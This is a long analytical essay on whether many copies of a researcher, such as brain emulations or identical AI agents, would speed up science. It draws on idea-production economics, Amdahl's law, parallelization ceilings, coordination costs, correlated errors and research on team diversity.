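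Hanson's assumption of no merging therefore seems sound for the early period to which he applied it. Merging, unlike emulation, would probably require engineers to understand how the brain stores knowledge. The assumption could fail later, and Hanson lists mind merging among the possible variations on his main scenario. If copies could merge, one copy might gain 1,000 years of experience in a year, and the group would have an advantage that no ordinary organisation could get by hiring more people.

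Artificial neural networks can already pool their learning to some extent if they start from the same weights. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained nine specialists from a shared base model and combined their changes. The merged model performed nearly as well as one trained on all nine subjects, and merging took almost no extra computation. Most of the gain came from the first five or six specialists. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) reports that one specialist's changes can disrupt another's skills.

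Somebody would probably try averaging copies of one emulation, since they also share a starting point. In a plain average of 1,000 copies, what each copy had learned in a year would get a weight of one thousandth. The average might keep what all the copies had learned, but it would lose almost all of a discovery that only one had made. Trial and error would also be much harder than it is with language models. Wang and colleagues built and tested 10,866 merged models, but each merged emulation would need about 20,000 chips to run, and a bad merge might produce a confused or suffering person.

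## What more parallel researchers do to the rate of discovery

Two copies of a physicist who prove the same theorem on Tuesday have made only one discovery, so progress may grow more slowly than the number of copies. Growth economists relate researchers to discoveries with an equation that goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^φ

A is the level of knowledge or technology in a field, such as the number of transistors that fit on a chip, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and the constant c converts their effort into progress. λ is the parallel exponent, and φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more.

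### Duplication and difficulty

λ concerns researchers who work at the same time. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers this year doubles this year's progress. The usual reason for a λ below 1 is that people duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. Poor communication and similar ways of thinking can lower it further.

φ concerns researchers who work one after another. Earlier discoveries can give later researchers better tools, which raises φ, or use up the easy ideas, which lowers it. If φ is 1, a constant number of researchers keeps A growing by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the percentage shrinks unless the field keeps adding people. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the same equation for percentage growth, with β in place of 1 − φ. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly.

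λ measures how much research effort is lost to duplication, as when two teams in a laboratory find out on Friday that they ran the same experiment all week. φ measures how much harder ideas become to find, as when a laboratory's only team needs two years for the kind of advance that once took one. Loading 1,000 copies onto machines one morning raises the number of researchers, L, but doesn't immediately change the stock of knowledge, A. λ therefore determines how much the pace of discovery jumps that day, and φ determines how quickly the jump wears off.

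### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

The best-known evidence on φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, a 2017 working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They defined research productivity as a technology's yearly percentage growth divided by the number of researchers working on it. They counted researchers as the number of people that research spending could have hired at the average earnings of male graduates.

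Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which is steady growth of about 35 percent a year. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind it grew 18-fold, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by a factor of 18. They found declines almost everywhere else they looked.

| Area | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
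|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| US corn yields (two measures of research) | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| US cotton yields (two measures of research) | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | 2.5 to −0.9 |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Sales of listed US companies | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Cotton is an exception on one of the two measures. Some cancer research also became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining. In an online appendix from 2019, Bloom and colleagues tried other ways of adjusting for wages, which lowered the estimated decline in research productivity for the whole economy to a little over 4 percent a year. An OECD essay on the debate that followed found considerable agreement that, in the data, steady percentage gains have tended to require more and more research.

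The chip industry had 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, and growth was no faster. But the later researchers were trying to improve a chip with about three million times as many transistors, so we can't infer from these figures how much faster the industry would have moved in 1971 with 18 times as many people. That means we can't conclude from them that λ is close to zero.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 without trying to measure it, partly because they saw no consensus on its value, and checked that their main results also held at 0.75. The choice affects how much harder it seems to have become to find ideas. With λ at 0.75, an 18-fold rise in researchers counts as about a 9-fold rise in effective effort, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 9 rather than 18. With λ at 0.5, it fell by a factor of about 4.

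β matters for copies because it determines how much progress a burst of research can bring. If the number of researchers stays constant, the equation implies that A grows by a factor of (1 + βgt)^(1/β) in t years, where g is the growth rate at the start. Suppose the chip industry and the US economy each get ten times as many researchers overnight, and λ is 1. Both would then get through ten years of their old staff's progress in one. Transistor counts would rise 14-fold that year instead of 1.4-fold, while productivity across the economy would rise by 13 percent instead of 1.5 percent. In both cases, the growth rate would jump to ten times its old level and then fall back to about six times by the end of the year.

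### Estimates of λ

Long-run growth figures do not determine λ and φ separately. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the ratio of technological growth to growth in research effort gives only a combined return to research, λ/β in the notation used here. For chips the ratio is 35 to 6.8, or about 5. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 fits that figure, but so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1. A sudden hundredfold increase in chip researchers would make progress 100 times as fast in the first case and 10 times as fast in the second.

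Other studies try to estimate λ separately by comparing how research effort and output vary across countries, industries and years. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which found strongly diminishing returns, with an average λ of about 0.2. Estimates tended to be higher when studies measured research effort by the number of workers, which is closer to what copying would increase.

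Erdil and colleagues give good reasons to distrust such low values. People who estimate λ often don't know which inputs to count. Progress in chess software, for example, might depend on the few people who write the leading program, on everyone who works on game-playing programs, or on faster computers. If a study counts the wrong people, their number will seem to have little effect on progress. Erdil and colleagues also write that the data often cannot rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers makes no difference.

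Copying would also differ from the expansions in these studies. When a field hires more people, the new ones may be less able than those already there, which makes extra researchers look less useful. The thousandth copy would be as able as the first. But Bloom and colleagues note that researchers duplicating each other's work could be a bigger problem if a field doubled within a year than if it grew gradually, and copying could expand a field a hundredfold in a morning.

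Copying researchers also does not copy their equipment. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a model of AI research in which computing power has an exponent of about two-thirds. If the researchers' exponent is the remaining third, having 100 times as many researchers with the same computers would speed up progress by a factor of less than 5.

The table shows how much faster discovery would go at first for different values of λ.

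| λ | 10 times as many researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times | Increase needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 32 | 1,000 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 | 16 times |

A λ of about 0.5 seems a reasonable working value for copies, but it is a compromise between the convenient assumption of 1 and the low statistical estimates. Nobody has measured λ for anything like copying.

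The gain from a group of copies also depends on how many people already work in the field. Twenty copies, each worth 3 to 10 average researchers, would add as much as 60 to 200 average researchers. With λ at 0.5, that would speed up a field of 1,000 people by 3 to 10 percent. In a specialty with only ten people, the same copies would make progress 2.6 to 4.6 times as fast. These estimates may be slightly low, because a star who does the work of six people is less likely to duplicate her own work than six people are to duplicate each other's.

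### What happens in crowded fields

Even when researchers avoid duplicating each other's work, their colleagues may not notice what they find. Johan Chu and James Evans studied this by comparing years when a field published few papers with years when it published many. Their paper, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), uses 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects.

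In years when more papers were published, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already well known, and the list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year. A new paper was less likely to ever join that list or displace earlier work. Chu and Evans suggest that people with too many papers to read rely on the well-known ones, so new ideas cannot gradually build an audience.

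This is evidence about attention, and only indirectly about discovery. A mature field may have a stable list of classics because those papers are right, and large fields differ from small ones in other ways. But if 1,000 copies of a physicist published at her usual rate in one specialty, their best paper could easily go unnoticed among the rest. A laboratory could reduce this problem by assigning a few copies to read everyone else's results, though those copies would do less research.

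### Steps that must happen in order

Adding researchers can speed up a single project only so much, because some steps cannot begin until others have finished. The idea-production equation omits this limit. For any λ above zero, it implies that enough researchers could achieve any rate of progress.

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for programs that run on several processors, describes the limit. If a fraction s of a job must happen in sequence and N workers share the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

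1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a tenth of a ten-year project is sequential. With 100 times as many researchers, the sequential part still takes a year, but the other nine years of work take about a month, so the project goes about 9 times as fast. With 1,000 times as many, it goes 9.9 times as fast, and adding more researchers can never make it go 10 times as fast.

Some of these steps are biological. A line of human cells that doubles once a day needs 20 days to grow from one cell to a million, no matter how many researchers there are. A study of whether a treatment lengthens the lives of mice takes as long as the mice live. The steps in building an instrument also have a fixed order, since engineers have to design a detector before they can machine its parts, and machine the parts before they can test the whole.

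Computation has sequential steps too. A weather simulation has to calculate noon before it can calculate one o'clock. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some problems are inherently serial in this way, so that adding processors does not help much.

Institutions also delay research. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists ethics approval for work on people and animals, biosafety approval, and legal agreements between universities over data, all of which can take many months. Peer review takes months more. The paper also mentions the years needed to train a scientist and the time taken by hiring and visas. Copying researchers would remove most of the delays from training, hiring and visas, but it would not speed up ethics approval.

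Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. *Scalable problems and memory bounded speedup* (Sun and Ni, 1992) compares this case with one in which the time is fixed and the job grows to fill it. With the same sequential tenth, 100 times as many workers can do about 90 times as much work in the original time, as long as all the extra work can be shared among them. A biology laboratory full of copies could not make one cell culture grow faster, but it could run many cultures side by side if it had enough incubators. Copies would therefore do more for a field with many independent problems than for one whose progress depends on answering a single question.

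### A ceiling on useful researchers

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, argues that the standard equation fails for very large groups, even when the work is spread over a whole field. He points out that a factory can at least make everything twice if it doubles all its inputs, but a laboratory that doubles its inputs and does everything twice ends up with two copies of the same blueprint, and the second is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks, have people work on them at the same time, and combine the results.

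He gives the example of a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. A constant λ, however, implies that a large enough team could. With λ at 0.5, a team 10 billion times as large would work 100,000 times as fast and do a year's work in about five minutes.

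Trammell's remedy is to add what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let people divide research and put it back together. An accurate simulator of the production line would be one example, because engineers could test many changes at once. The effective research effort is then either the number of researchers or the number that existing tools can usefully employ, whichever is smaller. The second number is the parallel ceiling. In the notation used above, the equation becomes

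dA/dt = c · min(L, P)^λ · A^φ

where P is the ceiling. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, λ is 0.5 and the ceiling is 5,000. With 5,000 researchers, the field would advance about 7 times as fast as before. With 10,000 or a million, it would still advance only 7 times as fast, whereas the standard equation gives 10 and 100. A low λ makes each additional researcher less useful, but above the ceiling additional researchers add nothing until somebody improves the tools.

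Better tools raise the ceiling, and Trammell thinks that in the past it has usually risen fast enough for a shortage of researchers to be the bigger constraint. That could change if the number of researchers suddenly began to grow much faster. He has in mind automated AI research, in which discoveries make room for more researchers, a feedback that could also occur with emulations. He distinguishes three cases:

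1. The ceiling rises at least as fast as the effective number of researchers. The standard equation then still holds, and progress can accelerate as much as it predicts.
2. The ceiling rises faster than the technology itself but more slowly than the number of researchers. Progress still accelerates without limit, but it takes longer.
3. The ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation can then raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep climbing.

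Trammell does not claim to know which case is right. He writes that hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises, and that raising it is a research problem with its own limits. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a short, fixed period to see when additional agents stop helping. Ideas would have little time to get harder to find, so the test would come closer to measuring λ and the ceiling than historical growth data can. His full paper also suggests examining past improvements to such a model to see which ones people could have found at the same time and which depended on earlier ones.

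The factory example is convincing evidence that some ceiling exists, but it doesn't show whether the ceiling is at 5,000 researchers or 50 million. Physics collaborations already employ thousands of people on one experiment, so a project with 20 copies, or even 1,000 spread over several problems, would probably stay below it. The ceiling matters much more for Shulman's scenario of millions of copies, but Trammell expects it to undergo a large one-time rise when machines replace human researchers, because new instances can start with the same knowledge and need no years of education. Emulations would share that advantage, though they couldn't exchange what they learn later as easily as software agents exchange files.

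### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary scientists, whose numbers grew slowly. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, reports interviews about a much more abrupt change. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each of their colleagues and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, increasing the amount of thinking 900-fold. The copies would run on additional hardware, and the companies' computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

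The researchers first estimated how much faster a large project of their own would have gone, then how much faster the whole field would advance.

| Researcher | Speedup of one project | Speedup of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly much more | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for the next 3 years' worth of progress, about 3 for the next 10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 for the next 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 for the next 10 |

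Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times, far below 900. Most of the five researchers said the main obstacle would be the time and computing power needed for experiments. They expected copies to help by writing code faster, catching mistakes, and choosing experiments more carefully, but disagreed about how much this would help. One thought competent researchers already choose experiments almost as well as anyone could. Researcher 3 thought better allocation of people and computers could speed up a project 10 to 100 times, while Researcher 5 put the gain at 5 percent.

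The interviewers always combined copies with speed, so the answers do not show what 30 copies at human speed would achieve. We can set rough bounds by assuming that copying and speed contributed equally. Each would then account for the square root of the total, so copies alone would make progress 1.4 to 4.5 times as fast. This corresponds to a λ between 0.1 and 0.44.

Amdahl's law gives a higher estimate. If waiting for experiments were the only obstacle, and the copies could divide all the thinking perfectly, the first 30-fold increase would bring most of the benefit. Thirty copies at human speed would make progress 1.9 times as fast on the lowest estimate and 12 times as fast on the highest. But thinking does not divide perfectly. One of the five researchers said that it might be "really hard to divide up the work" and that people might just create more work for each other, such as reviewing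 each other's code. The same researcher added that in real organisations, development can slow down as engineers join a project. This comment concerns numbers alone, and suggests that the true figure is closer to the lower bounds.

The scenario is also too generous when applied to emulations, because it assumes that the copies come with their own hardware. An early emulation would occupy about 20,000 AI chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments. In AI research, each additional copy would therefore use up chips, the resource that these researchers expected to run short.

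Forethought's sample was only five people, found through its own contacts, and their answers are from 2024. Later discussions have not settled the matter. In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), Toner, Beers and colleagues describe a July 2025 workshop where experts could not agree whether automated AI research would accelerate progress or level off. They warn that new data may not resolve the dispute, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how research works. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees again named computing power and data as limits. Two of them thought AI would find it fairly easy to come up with ideas but hard to tell the good ones from the bad.

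### Which fields would gain most

According to *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, how much AI can speed up a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. The same factors apply to emulations. An emulation can do any task that takes only a mind and a computer, as well as the original researcher could.

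Mathematics and theoretical computer science meet these conditions best. Almost all the work is thinking, and people can attack many open problems separately. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so a large group would not have to spend most of its time checking its ideas. Theoretical physics is similar until a theory needs an experiment to test it. Even in mathematics, copies would not speed up an argument that one person has to think through alone.

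Software and chip design would probably come next, since engineers can test many changes on computers and keep the ones that work. The gain would be smaller where each test requires a long computation, as in much AI research.

In laboratory chemistry and biology, copies could read more of the literature, design better experiments, and analyse the results sooner. But they would soon run out of benches, instruments and technicians, and a project would have to pay for more of these before it could use many more copies. If half of a field's time goes to waiting for these resources and for cells to grow, adding copies can at most double its speed.

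Clinical trials, research on ageing, and physics that depends on giant instruments would gain least from additional researchers. More researchers can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for ten years, although good ones might choose a better drug to test. A project with only 20 copies would therefore make the most difference by assigning them to a theoretical specialty with few researchers, because in drug development they would spend much of their time waiting for the same trials as everyone else.

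## Coordination costs and shared blind spots among copies

Even in a field with no experiments to wait for, 1,000 researchers do not get 1,000 times as much done as one, because they spend some of their time coordinating. Copies of one person would spend less time on this, but they would share that person's blind spots, and adding more copies would not remove them.

### Links, newcomers and the burden of knowledge

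In a group of n people, n(n − 1)/2 pairs may need to talk. Ten people form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and 1,000 form 499,500. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, pointed this out in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*.

If every pair needs to talk for half an hour a week, each member of a ten-person team spends four and a half hours of a 40-hour week talking. The group's total working time peaks at about 40 people, who get as much done as 20 people who never have to talk. With 80 people, each has half an hour a week left for work, so the group does the work of one person.

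Brooks also gave his name to the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Suppose ten engineers have three months of work left, or 30 person-months. Their manager hires ten newcomers, who each need two months of training that takes up half of one engineer's time. In those two months the engineers finish only 10 person-months of work. All 20 people then need another month for the remaining 20. The project takes three months, the same as without the newcomers, not counting any extra time spent on coordination as the number of pairs of people rises from 45 to 190.

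The economist Benjamin Jones described a slower process in 2009, which he called the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything. They study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists need colleagues to cover what they don't know. Large teams therefore result partly from how much there is to know, so better management alone cannot remove the need for them.

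### Which of these costs copying lowers

Copying avoids most of the time lost to training newcomers. If the manager saves the ten engineers' states one evening and loads ten copies the next morning, all 20 can start work at once and finish in a month and a half, not counting the time spent on extra conversations. This works only with a recent save, because a copy from a state saved five years ago would have to catch up on five years of the project.

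Conversations would also be shorter while the copies still share most of their memories. Halving the time per pair, to 15 minutes a week, doubles both the best group size, to about 80, and the group's maximum output. But the number of pairs still grows roughly with the square of the group's size, and at 160 copies the group would again do only one person's work.

Organisations avoid this collapse by limiting who talks to whom. If 1,000 people work in 100 teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of pairs falls from 499,500 to 9,450. Copies could do the same, but somebody would still have to make the teams' results fit together. Trammell points out that a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, spread out across promising directions and integrate their work. The same is true of emulations.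 If one team changes the operating voltage of a detector, the teams designing the other parts need to know, even if everyone is a copy of the same physicist.

Trust should be an advantage. Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins, which would save time on contracts, supervision and disputes over credit. He also expects clans to discourage their members from arguing or competing, to keep the clan united. That could hurt a research group, which needs people who will tell a colleague that her result is wrong.

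Closeness within a clan can also make it harder to work with outsiders. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a speculative essay about biological clones, suggests that large clans would develop private languages and accumulate methods that work well for their own members but not necessarily for anyone else. In a laboratory that employs both copies and ordinary scientists, the copies might work quickly together but explain themselves badly to everyone else.

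Copying helps least with the burden of knowledge, because a copied brain can't hold more than the original. It might even encourage narrower specialisation, since copies share their training, which makes it practical to prepare emulations for a tiny subject. Those specialists would depend on each other as much as human specialists do.

### How many opinions 1,000 copies have

When copies of one physicist each choose what to work on, many will choose the same problem for the same reasons. A coordinator can fix this by assigning problems from a numbered list, but a mistake that every copy shares is much harder to fix.

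Statisticians can measure the damage when a group pools its judgements. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance v, and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

v · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m fully independent estimates has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judgements that the group is worth:

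m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 20 judges count as | 1,000 judges count as | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between copies' errors, ρ, is 0.5, 1,000 copies count as about two independent judges, and so do a million. A group of 1,000 different people, for whom ρ might be 0.1, would count as about ten. Nobody has measured ρ for emulations. It would presumably be close to 1 when the copies start, if they all get the same question and the same information, and then fall as they diverge. A project could estimate it by giving its copies old problems with known answers and checking how often they get the same ones wrong.

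The formula applies to pooled judgement, not divided labour. A thousand copies that each check a different page of a long calculation do 1,000 researchers' worth of checking. But if they all vote on whether the calculation's method is sound, the laboratory learns little more than it would from asking one or two of them.

Checking each other's work falls somewhere in between. Suppose a physicist overlooks a certain kind of error 10 percent of the time. Two independent reviewers would both miss it 1 percent of the time. Two copies whose oversights have a correlation of 0.5 would both miss it 5.5 percent of the time.

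Copies may also agree too easily. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups may not be the best choice for complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right. Copies would find it easier to convince each other, with bad arguments as well as good ones, because the same arguments appeal to all of them.

### Hong and Page's theorem

*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) presents the best-known argument for variety in groups. Hong and Page simulated a search for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every problem solver had three step sizes between 1 and 12. A solver with steps of 1, 4 and 11 looked 1 point ahead, then 4, then 11, moving whenever it found a higher value and stopping when none of the three steps led to one. In a group, each solver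 started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when none of them could find a higher value.

Hong and Page ranked all possible solvers by how well they did alone, and compared the ten best with ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the random group averaged 94.5 and the best group 92.6. The best solvers took similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that a large enough random group of solvers will beat an equally large group of top performers picked from a big enough pool. The proof rests on four main assumptions: no solver ever makes a solution worse, none always finds the best solution, for every other solution at least one solver can improve on it, and one solver is better than all the rest.

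The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked this result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). In her explanation of the proof, each face of a die stands for one of six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, and by assumption the six together never get stuck. If the die is instead thrown 10,000 times and only the best fifty solvers are kept, they will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best one, which by assumption sometimes gets stuck. The theorem therefore compares a mixed group with a group of clones, a comparison unusually relevant to emulation. Thompson concluded that the theorem has no bearing on hiring, because employers cannot clone applicants.

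Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists an unlimited supply of identical copies among the theorem's assumptions and proves a rival theorem, without clones, in which ability beats diversity. This is a good objection to using the original theorem in politics or hiring, but it is much weaker here because an emulation project could supply such copies.

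Another of Thompson's objections still holds. In the model, fifty copies do no better than one because each repeats the same search from where the last one stopped. Thompson compares them to ten copies of an algorithm that paint the same wall ten times, whereas copies of a person could paint ten different walls. So the theorem helps explain why copies might all get stuck at the same point, but not how much work they could do before that.

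*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) identified a separate weakness in the simulation. In its replication of the original result, random groups of nine beat the nine best solvers on 97.6 percent of 1,000 landscapes. But when every value on a landscape is random, the steps that work well there are no help on the next one, so the "best" solvers are merely lucky. Grim and colleagues then made neighbouring points similar, so that skill carried over between landscapes. Once the landscapes were smooth enough, the group of top performers narrowly won. Random groups won again when there were more step sizes to choose from, and variety mattered more in larger groups. In many respects, groups that mixed top performers with random solvers did better than either kind alone.

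Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found another reason for the random group's success. In nearly half of their runs, its ten members had all 12 possible step sizes between them, so the group could try every one. On landscapes with a structure that skill could exploit, groups chosen for ability did clearly better when groups were small and tasks were simple, while diverse groups did slightly better when groups were large and tasks were complex.

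A star physicist's skill carries over between problems, so a handful of copies would probably do better than a handful of random physicists. In the models, a group of 1,000 does better with at least some variety than with copies alone. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* notes that in earlier research, variety mattered more when a group estimated a quantity, and ability mattered more for difficult mathematical or technical problems. Copies may therefore do better at proving a theorem than at judging which research programme will succeed.

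### A hundred Einsteins

Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Einstein helped found quantum theory but never accepted that its probabilities were fundamental. Niels Bohr spent decades answering his objections, but a hundred Einsteins would all have shared those objections and had nobody to answer them.

Trammell was writing about AI models, whose instances have similar biases. He expects that engineers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because artificial networks are much easier to alter than brains. Emulations would inherit more of the brain's limits, at least while engineers can make only the few tweaks that Hanson assumes.

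Real science offers some evidence of how a dominant point of view affects a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields, defined by the content of their articles, that had lost an eminent scientist with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

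After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more. Total output hardly changed. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and drew on different earlier work. The number of their papers among the most cited 1 percent rose even more, by about 38 percent.

Azoulay and colleagues think that the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to deter outsiders. Stars did not seem to keep them away by controlling money or journals, although collaborators who had such control could limit entry after the star was gone. If so, a laboratory that published the work of 1,000 copies of a star might discourage the people most likely to correct her mistakes. The copies would also not retire or die on a human timetable.

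This extrapolates from one kind of science, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with very small or very large teams. A secret project would not deter outsiders in this way, but its researchers would not hear from outsiders either.

### Small teams and large ones

A project with 1,000 copies must also decide whether to run them as one team or many. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Smaller teams scored higher on its disruption index, which is high when later work cites a paper but not that paper's sources, and low when later work cites both. Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist* reports that solo authors were 72 percent more likely to be disruptive than teams of five.

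Most of the difference appeared within individual careers, as the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so it can't be explained just by original people preferring to work alone. Small teams also cited older and less popular work. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans advises funders to act like venture capitalists and back many largely disconnected efforts.

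That finding is now in serious dispute. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) point out that large teams cite more references, which automatically lowers the index because later papers are more likely to cite at least one of them. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, the pattern reversed. It also reversed under a new index that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the scores.

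Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new index classes almost all important work as disruptive. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the old index classed as developing earlier work, the new one classed 106 as disruptive. Among papers with the same number of references, they still found teams more likely than single authors to produce work that strongly develops existing ideas.

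Other studies have found that team size has almost no effect on disruption. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) adjusted for publication date and the length of reference lists, and found that going from two authors to 25 raised disruption by only 0.09 standard deviations. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes the question as unsettled.

The case for small teams of copies therefore rests more on how the number of conversations grows with team size than on this evidence. Splitting copies into small teams would also not reproduce the independence that Evans recommends. A thousand different people split into 200 separate teams of five would form largely disconnected teams, but 200 copies of the same team would probably revive the same forgotten papers.

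### What variety costs

The simplest remedy is to scan more people, but going further down the ranking lowers average ability. The next table estimates the loss for a project that picks from the 15 million publishing scientists by their records, assuming half of the physicists' recorded advantage carries over to a copy (a σ of about 0.43). The last column extends the formula for pooled judgement to 1,000 emulations divided equally among the originals, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between copies of the same person and 0.1 between copies of different people.

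| Originals | Average ability, relative to copying only the best | Independent judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 94% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 86% | 7.1 |
| 100 | 70% | 9.6 |
| 300 | 64% | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 57% | 9.9 |

Copying ten researchers instead of one lowers average ability by about a seventh and more than triples the number of independent judgements. Going from ten to several hundred lowers that average by another quarter and adds fewer than three independent judgements. The loss would be greater in a small field. Among 15,000 specialists, the ten best would average 81 percent of the best one's ability, and the 300 best only 52 percent. Each additional original must also agree to a fatal scan, and technicians may have to spend months checking the emulation.

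Several hundred originals would still make sense for a project covering many subjects, since no ten people know medicine, chip design and military planning. In the market Hanson describes, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, but any one occupation might have only a few of them. On the same assumptions, an occupation with three clans would have about four independent judgements, however many emulations worked in it.

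**Copying whole teams.** Hanson expects emulations to be copied mostly in whole teams, which in large labour markets would start and end together and almost never break up. A team of ten who already work well together would keep its division of roles, its habits of criticism and its 45 working relationships. If its members were the ten best researchers, the loss in ability would be the 14 percent in the table. A team chosen because it works well together would probably lose more. Most of the benefit comes with the first team, though, which already counts as 5.3 independent judges, while 100 copies of it count as only 7.1.

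**Sending copies to study different fields** requires no further scans and gives up no general ability, but it takes years. It should reduce errors that come from what the physicist knows more than errors that come from how she thinks. If it lowered the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3, 1,000 copies would count as 3.3 independent judges instead of two.

How much ability the copies lose depends on how far they move from their original field. A physicist who takes up a neighbouring branch of physics may lose very little. If a one-in-a-million researcher worth seven average physicists kept only half of her portable advantage after moving to biology, she would be worth about three average biologists.

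The project would also have to avoid mixing these specialists too soon. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) reports a simulation in which groups did best when people with different abilities worked side by side. In the long run, groups also did better when people with similar knowledge worked side by side, because this preserved variety across the whole network. This suggests keeping copies who study turbulence together for some years, and apart from those who study superconductors.

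**Assigning opposing approaches.** A coordinator could assign some copies to theories that the physicist thinks are wrong. The copies would lose no ability, but some of their work would go into approaches with worse prospects. If a fifth of them work on approaches that are half as productive, the group gives up a tenth of its expected output. This is a small loss for protection against every copy backing the same wrong theory. Real disagreement would work much better, because someone who doesn't believe a theory may give up just before the step that a believer would have tried.

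If the first hardware can run only 20 emulations, as it might, copying a few more researchers seems the best choice. Twenty copies of the best physicist would count as 1.9 independent judges, while two copies each of the ten best would count as 6.1, though their average ability would be 14 percent lower.

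## What teams of identical AI agents show about copied workers

Nobody can run copies of a physicist yet, so the nearest existing test of copying a worker is a team of identical AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, writing files, running programs and sending messages. Companies already run 1,000 copies of a model on a single job. When all the agents in a team start from the same trained network, they begin with the same knowledge and blind spots, as copies of one emulation would.

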